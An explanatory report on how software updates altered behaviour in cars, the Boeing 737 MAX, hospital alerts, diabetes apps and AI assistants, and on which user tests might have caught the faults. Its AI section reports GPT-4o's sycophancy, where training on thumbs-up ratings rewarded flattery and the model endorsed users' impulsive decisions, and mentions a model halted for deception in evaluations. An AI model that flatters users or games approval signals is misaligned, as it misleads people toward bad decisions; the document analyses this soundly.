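Carmakers can change a car's software wirelessly, through over-the-air updates. In September 2023, Tesla's new Full Self-Driving software made a car swerve, and the driver discovered the fault by having to correct it. Mohanty and colleagues, who retell the incident from an earlier account, add that several other drivers had similar problems and that confusion about what had changed was widespread. Tesla might have found the fault without drivers by running the old and new software on recorded journeys. But to measure how many drivers would correct it in time, Tesla would have had to test them on a closed track or in a simulator.

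A driver may not understand the old version well either. Endsley (2017), in *Autonomous driving systems*, recorded her own experience of driving a Tesla Model S for six months. She reported trouble forming a mental model of the automation and keeping track of which functions were on, a problem called mode confusion. Some modes also interacted in ways she didn't expect. She was one driver, and an expert on automation, so we can't tell from her diary how common these problems are. A driver who doesn't understand her car well might also miss a change in it, as people who hadn't learned the old model often seemed to in Wang and Yin's experiments.

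#### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla sent its cars a software update that changed how they warn and restrict drivers. Tesla's Autopilot system adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, and its Autosteer feature steers the car within its lane. While Autopilot is on, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating in August 2021 because of eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed nearly 1,000 crashes and focused on 322, according to the trade publication Digital Dealer. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) mentions at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

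Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as measures for keeping drivers attentive that might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse. A driver might stop paying attention, fail to notice that Autosteer had switched off, or not realise she was using it where it worked poorly. Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars to settle the investigation.

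The new software made visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off. It added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, used it away from motorway-style roads or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of Autosteer. The details depended on the car's hardware. Tesla began sending out the software around 12 December and planned to notify owners by letter on 10 February 2024, so some drivers may have encountered the new warnings before the letter.

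In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate. It cited 20 crashes and concerns from its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla had told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall had not included other updates Tesla had sent out that seemed to address the same concerns.

By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is 98.8%, which is high for a recall, but it presumably includes cars whose owners never switched on the optional part, and it doesn't show whether drivers paid more attention to the road.

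The 20 crashes aren't enough to answer that question either. Suppose a group of cars has 40 crashes in 100 million miles on Autosteer before an update. After the update, some drivers use Autosteer less because the stricter warnings annoy them, and the cars have 30 crashes in 60 million miles. The number of crashes has fallen by a quarter, but the rate has risen from 0.4 to 0.5 per million miles. To judge the remedy, the regulator would need to know how far people drove with Autosteer on, and preferably also the crash rate of cars without the update over the same months.

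The staggered rollout almost provided that comparison, but the cars updated first had different hardware from the rest. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* explains that the company started with cars that had a camera inside the cabin and one of two recent versions of its Autopilot computer. A difference in crashes between the early and late groups could therefore have come from the hardware. Tesla could have made a fair comparison by choosing at random which of the camera-equipped cars to update first and updating the others a few weeks later.

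Larger alerts also help only if drivers understand them. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) describes a study by a US insurance institute that found drivers don't always understand important information on driver-assistance displays.

A test before the release could probably have exposed weaknesses in the remedy. Owners used to the old warnings would drive on a closed track, half with the old software and half with the new. The tester would record how long they looked away from the road, whether they braked for a dummy fire engine in their lane, and how long they took to realise that Autosteer had switched off and they were steering. The drivers would have to choose their own settings, since a test with every option switched on would overstate the benefit of an optional remedy. They would also need to return after several weeks of ordinary use, because people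 may learn to satisfy a warning without looking up.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Tesla's drivers knew that their cars had Autosteer, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX flew with an automatic function that their manuals and training had not adequately explained.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. When the wing met the oncoming air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further. An aircraft stalls if this angle gets too high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

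MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots could stop or reverse it with the switches they normally use to adjust, or trim, the stabiliser. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A faulty sensor could make this repeat indefinitely.

#### What Boeing assumed

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains the rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, because the control column would become heavy, the nose would drop and a wheel beside them would turn as the stabiliser moved. It also assumed that they would trim the aircraft back at once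 and, if the stabiliser kept moving, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off the stabiliser's motor. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A more serious rating would also have required Boeing to analyze the system more rigorously, which could have revealed significant problems in the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The rating depended on an untested assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, and that assumption therefore helped to justify doing less testing.

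Boeing tested MCAS with pilots in a simulator, repeated the testing in 2016 after revising the system, and arrived at the same hazard rating. The tests were flawed because Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, without simulating the broken sensor that would cause the movement. A broken sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produces messages that the two sides' speed and altitude readings disagree. Crews in the air therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, not just the stabiliser movement that pilots faced in the simulator. The tests also left out repeated MCAS activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

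#### What the crews faced

A faulty angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS on three flights, the first two on the same Lion Air aircraft in October 2018. On all three, the stick shaker started during take-off, and the crew had conflicting speed and altitude readings before MCAS moved the stabiliser.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | Countered several MCAS inputs, cut off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again | Landed, after flying on with manual trim |
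| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 inputs in six minutes with the trim switches, but not the last few in full | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first input in part and the second in full, then apparently cut off the motor; it was apparently back on shortly before the end | Crashed, killing 157 people |

The crew who landed cut off the motor only after several MCAS inputs. They also worked through three checklists, two of them for the misleading speed and altitude readings. The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed.

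Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but both Lion Air crews took about eight, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. The first MCAS input on each flight lasted only ten seconds. If the stabiliser moved at a steady rate, it had completed 30% of its movement after three seconds and 80% after eight. The later inputs were difficult for another reason. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a *continuous* movement as a runaway stabiliser, but this one stopped whenever they trimmed against it and started again five seconds later. A crew that had never heard of MCAS could easily have thought each correction had worked.

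Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond properly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). They also criticised the airline for not grounding the aircraft after faults on earlier flights, a maintenance problem that better user testing would not have fixed.

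#### A notice between the two crashes

The second crash, in Ethiopia, is some evidence of how far a notice can help. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing what pilots might experience after a sensor failure and instructing them to cut off the stabiliser motor and leave it off. The NTSB later noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the MAX four months before the second crash. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cut-off switches and seem to have used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief movements of the electric trim, which suggests that the motor was back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

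Investigators disagree about how much of this to attribute to the crew. Ethiopia's final report gives MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The French air-accident agency, the BEA (2023), agreed that MCAS had contributed but objected to how the report handled the crew's performance. US and French investigators also suggested that Ethiopian Airlines had not trained its pilots adequately in the new measures, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. Sending the notice was not enough in either case. If the US and French investigators are right, the airline received the information but its pilots could not act on it under pressure. If the Ethiopian investigators are right, even a crew that used the recommended switches could lose the aircraft.

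#### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It said Boeing should redo the parts of its MAX safety assessments that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time considering every alert that could accompany the fault. Where pilots might respond differently, Boeing should change the design, the procedures or the training. The NTSB also said that makers of other airliners should do the same, and that the FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.

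The NTSB also wanted the FAA to develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses, and then to require manufacturers to use them. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The last two recommendations concerned tools to help crews find the most urgent problem when many alerts appear together.

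By inference, a simulator test could have exposed the MCAS problem if it had failed the sensor itself and reproduced all the effects of that failure. The crews would be ordinary airline pilots who had flown the older 737 and had received only the manuals and training planned for airlines. They would not know that a fault was coming. The tester would record how long they took to identify the problem, which checklist they chose first and whether they got the aircraft back into trim.

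Such a test could have been small. If the failure made one crew in five lose control, a test with 20 crews would have had a 99% chance of seeing this happen at least once (1 − 0.8²⁰). A rate that high is plausible, because two of the three crews who met the failure in service crashed, though three flights are too few to estimate it. The same test would probably miss a rarer problem, since it would have only an 18% chance of revealing a failure that made one crew in a hundred lose control.

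### Hospital alerts that stopped or misfired

A crash is obvious, but doctors may not notice when a hospital's computer stops reminding them to order a test, because the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who doesn't need the test.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital's record system showed alerts when, for example, a patient was due for a screening test. For each failure, the researchers used the number of alerts before and after the problem to estimate how many the system should have produced during it, adjusting for the day of the week and gradual growth. Comparing an alert with its own history is weaker than using a control group, but better than any comparison in the aircraft and car records.

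| Alert | What changed | Estimated effect | Duration | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code | 9,774 alerts missing | November 2009 to February 2013 | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone edited the rule, apparently by mistake | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Researchers reviewed graphs of old alerts |
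| All reminders | A software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | About three days | Many users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | An outside drug database failed after a server restart | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately |

These figures count alerts, and the same alert could appear several times for one patient, so the number of patients affected was lower than the totals. The researchers did not measure how many tests doctors failed to order or whether any patient was harmed.

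Users reported the two failures that produced extra alerts, but not the two that removed alerts. After the upgrade, for example, the system suggested a mammogram, a Pap smear and a cholesterol test for a healthy two-month-old boy. The missing lead alerts went unreported for more than two years, even though the reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds kept working. Someone then removed the faulty conditions from the rule without recording the change, and the alert was working again before the researchers discovered that it had stopped.

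The amiodarone alert failed so gradually that even someone watching the totals might have missed it. The alert looked for the drug's old code, 40, in patients' records. When the code changed to 7099, patients who started the drug were recorded under the new code, which the alert did not recognise. Existing patients kept the old code, so their alerts continued. The alert also applied only to patients who had taken the drug for at least a year, so the change had no visible effect for the first year. Alerts then gradually became rarer as new patients replaced old ones. Over the whole period, about 29% of the expected alerts were missing.

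Wright and colleagues then asked hospitals' chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical computing, whether they had seen similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Eighteen had seen malfunctions connected with an upgrade of their record system, and 18 with a change to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from user reports, and nine from continuing tests of the system. Those who had seen more malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are. The figure for user reports probably depends on which faults users can see, so hospitals that rely on complaints will mostly learn about extra alerts.

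Wright, Ai and colleagues later reported similar patterns across different hospitals and record systems, including faults that appeared during upgrades (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018). Wright, Nelson and colleagues described nine more cases involving how a patient takes a drug, again with both false and missing alerts (*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, 2022).

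#### Which tests could have caught them

The 2016 paper recommends that hospitals retest both old and new alert rules after any related change and after major upgrades. The hospital had no such process when the lead alert failed. An automated check could have run each of the 201 active alerts on one invented patient who should trigger it and one who should not. This would probably have caught the lead failure and the faulty upgrade. It might have missed the amiodarone failure if the invented patient's record was created before the code changed and still contained code 40. To catch that failure, the check would have needed a patient record created after the change, with a prescription dated more than a year back.

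A user test is an expensive way to find a missing alert, but it can show how much the alert matters. Doctors used to the reminders could work through a set of invented patients, with some of the doctors using the old release and the rest using the new one. If one patient were a two-year-old with no lead test, the tester would compare how many doctors in each group ordered the test. Most might order it anyway, in which case the missing alert would do little harm, but fewer would order it if they had come to rely on the reminder. The same test could measure whether many wrong alerts made doctors dismiss a correct one, which can't be determined from Wright and colleagues' logs. This too is an inference, and no test before a release would have caught the fault in the drug database, because it began with a server restart.

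### Diabetes alarms after a phone update

The hospital at least controlled most of the software its alerts depended on. Many people with diabetes get their alarms through an app on their own phone, and the phone's maker can change the conditions under which the app works.

A continuous glucose monitor tracks a person's blood sugar and can send its readings to a phone app, which sounds an alarm when the level becomes dangerous. In February 2025, the FDA (2025), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, warned that some users of these monitors and of insulin pumps had not received or not heard their alarms. Possible causes included a new version of the phone's operating system that the app did not support. Even a security update could change existing alert settings. Wireless earphones, a car's audio system or a "do not disturb" mode that the user had forgotten to switch off could also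 change the volume or block an alarm.

As with the missing lead alerts, users saw nothing unusual. The FDA learned of the problem from reports of people missing alarms they thought they had set up correctly. In some cases, the missed alarms may have contributed to serious harm, including death. The notice doesn't give the number of reports or separate cases that followed an update from those with other causes, so nobody can use it to estimate the risk of updating a phone. Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority, repeated the warning in *Missing Safety Alerts For Smartphone-Compatible Diabetes Devices* and added that it had received no local reports. That could mean that no alarms had failed there, or that people who missed one didn't know to report it.

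The FDA advised users to turn off automatic updates until the app's maker had confirmed that the new version was compatible. It also advised them to confirm their settings and watch whether alarms arrive after an update or after adding a new accessory, and to check the settings at least once a month. This advice is a sensible stopgap, but it leaves each patient to test whether the app still works after each change, and it delays security fixes for the phone. The FDA added that it was working with manufacturers to make sure that phone and app settings are tested continuously and that users hear quickly about any change in the recommended settings.

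An app maker could probably have found some of these failures by testing new versions of the operating system with people who already used the app. Participants would keep their own phones, earphones and sleep settings, because the failures would be less likely to appear on a laboratory phone with default settings. Over a week or two, the app would sound practice alarms at unannounced times, including at night, and the app maker would compare how many people responded within five minutes on the old and new versions. As soon as someone responded, the app would have to tell them that the alarm was practice, so that they didn't treat a blood-sugar problem they didn't have. The phone's maker decides when to release a new version, so the app maker would have to test on that schedule, even when the app itself hadn't changed.

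## Reports from AI assistants after faulty updates

Companies that run AI assistants can change them for millions of people within a day and undo the change almost as fast. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 each did this with faulty updates, then publicly explained which tests they had run and why those tests missed the problem.

Both companies were describing their own failures and had an obvious interest in how readers judged them. They also wrote only about updates that many people complained about. A company would probably never write such an account of an update that led people to worse decisions without annoying them, just as no doctor reported the missing lead alerts in Boston. Neither company published measurements of what users achieved before and after the change, so readers can't tell from these accounts how much harm followed.

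### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it often tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one new model.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It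 called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The new model complimented people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026).

OpenAI had reviewed the model in four ways before the release.

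| Review | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

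None of these reviews included a specific test for sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' unease.

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a copy of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. The team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In OpenAI's account, testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In both accounts, testers had doubts and the A/B test outweighed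 them. If the New York Times is right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its own account describes.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. People noticed anyway, presumably because the flattery was so blatant. A slower rollout might not have helped much if OpenAI had kept watching the same ratings, since those had looked good in the A/B test.

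### Why approval ratings missed the problem

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says sycophantic models may exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them, producing answers that look preferable without being better. A test based on those same people's preferences will then favour the worse model.

Suppose 1,000 people describe a plan to an assistant, and 300 of the plans have a serious flaw. The old release points out the flaw in 240 of them and approves all the other plans. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of those that don't. The old release gets

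760 × 0.9 + 240 × 0.6 = 828

thumbs-up. A new release that approves every plan gets 900. Approval has risen from 82.8% to 90%, but nobody hears about a flaw any more.

In March 2026, *Science* published a Stanford study in which 11 models took the user's side in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Users are unlikely to press thumbs-down on an answer that makes them more certain of a bad decision.

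The A/B test also wasn't an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up to see whether it had improved. High ratings could mean that the model was more useful or that it had learned what people reward, and OpenAI couldn't tell which from the count alone.

The timing of user feedback made this worse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate an answer as soon as they read it, but someone who leaves a job on bad advice may not regret it for months. Usage figures have a similar weakness, because people will probably return more often to an assistant that always agrees with them. The employees who spoke to the Times recalled that users were more likely to return daily to the new version.

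The expert testers had an advantage because they could compare the model's answers with how OpenAI wanted it to behave. A user test could have given ordinary people the same kind of standard. For example, participants could ask for advice on plans with a known flaw, some using the old release and some the new one. The tester would count how many found the flaw before committing to the plan. In the invented example above, that count would fall sharply while approval rose.

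### What OpenAI promised and what it did later

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- add tests for sycophancy, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- let volunteers try some models in an opt-in "alpha" phase before release;
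- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests appeared within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 on a fixed set of messages that could draw out sycophantic answers, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured how common sycophantic answers were in early A/B tests, an outcome that could reveal the fault its A/B test had missed in April. It found a drop of 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

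On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares that version with the one from August, using new tests on topics such as emotional reliance. OpenAI published the comparison on 27 October, more than three weeks after people started using the new version.

Bad results on these tests do not always stop a release. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in simulated long conversations with difficult users, the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway because an online experiment showed no increase in bad responses, and promised to investigate the difference. That may have been reasonable, because OpenAI had made the simulated conversations much harder than typical ones. But online tests can easily miss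 rare harm. If the rate of bad conversations doubled from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a test of 10,000 conversations with each model would find, on average, only one more bad conversation with the new model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The August tests also included conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, so OpenAI could check before a release whether the new model still made those errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also lists a test on user-flagged cases. Such tests cover only errors that users noticed, and few people flag an answer for agreeing with them too much.

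There is one report of a behaviour problem stopping a launch. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after finding deceptive behaviour in internal evaluations, according to Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026). Deception is more serious than an ingratiating tone, so the halt doesn't show that OpenAI would now hold back an update like the one from April 2025. It is harder to find evidence that the opt-in alpha phase took place.

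On 29 October 2026, OpenAI tried again to make ChatGPT less flattering. It updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan, to give shorter answers with fewer compliments. Infobae reports how the new version compared with the version from three weeks earlier.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length on health questions | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
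| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Higher scores are better. OpenAI adjusts the HealthBench scores for length, so shorter answers alone shouldn't explain the drop. The fall of about three points on MentalHealthBench is hard to attribute to chance. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old version's was similar, the fall is 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. The new version also made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August.

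OpenAI had promised to disclose limitations like these, and it did so on the day of the update. But it put them in a technical addendum and showed the factual error rates only in a graph. The news site Mixed pointed out that the release note included no results on whether flattery had decreased. A free user who saw only the new, more matter-of-fact tone could reasonably think the assistant had also become more accurate.

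### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse in spring 2026 although the models it ran on had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
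| Removal of old reasoning from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Limit on answer length | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

#### The default setting

Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Anthropic set the default to high when it brought Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February. Some users then waited so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the decision in a message in the product.

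Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at start-up and a control for choosing the effort level, but most people stayed on medium, which could easily have looked like satisfaction. Some probably preferred the faster setting, but others may have ignored the notice or never connected their worse results with the effort level. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

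The offline tests had correctly predicted that quality would fall a little. Anthropic misjudged how much that would matter to people, which a score on stored tasks can't measure. A tester could have had programmers do the same kind of work at both settings and measured whether the shorter waits saved more time than the extra mistakes wasted. The default deserves most of the testing because most people will use it. OpenAI runs its safety evaluations at ChatGPT's lowest reasoning settings for the same reason.

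#### Resumed sessions

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to the reasons for each edit. It also caches recent input, which makes the next request faster and cheaper, but the cache expires after a period without activity. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the software to delete old reasoning a single time when someone resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour, because processing it again would cost extra.

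A bug made the software delete the agent's earlier reasoning again at every later turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the software deleted even the reasoning from the current step. The agent kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made the earlier edits. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance faster than expected.

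The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Even after complaints arrived, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

#### The length limit

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write long answers. On 16 April, the day it launched, Anthropic told the model in its standing instructions to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

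When Anthropic investigated the complaints, it removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. The update, like the one to GPT-6 Luna, was meant to shorten answers but also made them worse.

InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure to an evaluation set that was too narrow, but a drop this small is hard to detect even with the right kind of task. Suppose an agent passes 80% of tasks before a change and 77% after it. A tester would need about 2,900 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. But a test with a few dozen programmers would almost certainly miss such a drop, because people vary more than repeated runs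 of an agent.

### Why Anthropic's own staff missed the faults

Software companies often rely on "dogfooding", in which employees use the product for their own work. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code, but many had a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal-only experiment with message queues made the session bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the software displayed the model's reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed the bug even when testing public versions.

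The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a tester who opens a new session for every task would never see it. Anthropic called this a corner case. But the programmer Simon Willison had 11 sessions open when he read the explanation and does a lot of his work in old sessions, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. A situation that is rare in testing may be routine for some users. A user test before the release would also have missed the bug unless participants had left a task half-finished and returned to it more than an hour later.

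Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version. This should help with differences between versions, but it wouldn't by itself have exposed a bug that the display change was also hiding in public versions. It also promised to run broad evaluations on every model after each change to the standing instructions, and to test the effect of each line. Changes that could make the agent less capable would go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

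### Why complaints were hard to interpret

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could hardly distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints seemed to reflect a general decline with no single cause.

A serious fault in a small part of a product barely changes the total. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of sessions, and a bug triples that rate in the 5% of sessions that people resume after a break. The overall rate becomes

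0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 3% = 1.1%.

If complaints often vary by a tenth from week to week, this increase looks like normal variation. A developer who counted complaints about resumed sessions separately would see that their rate had tripled, but would first have to suspect that resumed sessions mattered.

People also report changes that haven't happened, as participants often did in Mohanty and colleagues' face-recognition experiment. This gives developers some reason to doubt complaints that a model has become worse, but in this case the complaints were "grounded in real problems" (Willison, 2026).

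Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, InfoQ reports. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her analysis is useful because it came from outside Anthropic and used logs of what the agent did rather than opinions. But it had no comparison group, and the mix of tasks could have changed over the same months. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims.

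Anthropic could have run a simple check on its explanation. None of the three changes was in effect between 11 and 15 April, so complaints should have dipped on those days, except among people who hadn't yet installed the fix. The company published no complaint counts to show whether they did.

The same difficulty had come up seven months earlier, with faults in the computers that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that on 5 August 2025 the company's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how requests were distributed made this far more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two other faults overlapped with this one. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make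 a model skip the most probable next word.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one request go to the wrong kind of server. Even at a 0.8% error rate, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). But the errors clustered because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others saw nothing unusual.

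Anthropic gave several reasons for its slow response. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users hadn't reported. No user test of a new release could have caught the jump on 29 August, because users had the same release as the day before. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. These would be more likely to catch such a fault, but they wouldn't show whether people were working around it.

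Complaints can also follow an update that does what its developer intended. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users disliked its colder tone, and OpenAI gave paying users access to the old model again, according to Particle News. By OpenAI's own measurements, the new model was far less sycophantic. Some of the people who complained may have missed the flattery, while others may have lost ways of working that they had built around GPT-4o. Counting complaints would not distinguish these groups, so OpenAI would have had to compare how well people did with each model to know which group needed help.

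## When regulated industries repeat user tests after a change

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how to test the updates that went wrong. Companies that make medical devices, nuclear control rooms or cars have less freedom, because a regulator can keep their products out of use. Testing every change with users would cost too much, so these industries need a way to decide which changes justify a user test.

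Much of the detail is in guidance, which describes what a regulator expects. A company can take a different approach if it can show that it still meets the law. Technical standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

### One changed alarm screen

Suppose a company sells intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The alarm screen lists each patient's readings as numbers. The company wants to replace the numbers with a coloured symbol for each patient and move the button that silences an alarm.

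The binding US regulation requires makers of certain devices to validate their designs, and to review and document any changes. It also incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485, under which designs must meet usability requirements. But the regulation lets companies decide when to test with users.

The FDA adds detail in two guidance documents. The one from 2016 covers how to run such tests. The newer one, which the agency has applied since 1 August 2026, covers which results to include when a company asks for permission to sell a device. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing on the newer document, goes through its four questions:

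- A. Is this a change to a device that the FDA has already authorised?
- B. Does it affect the user interface, the intended users or uses, the place of use, the training or the labelling?
- C. Does it create a new critical task or affect an existing one?
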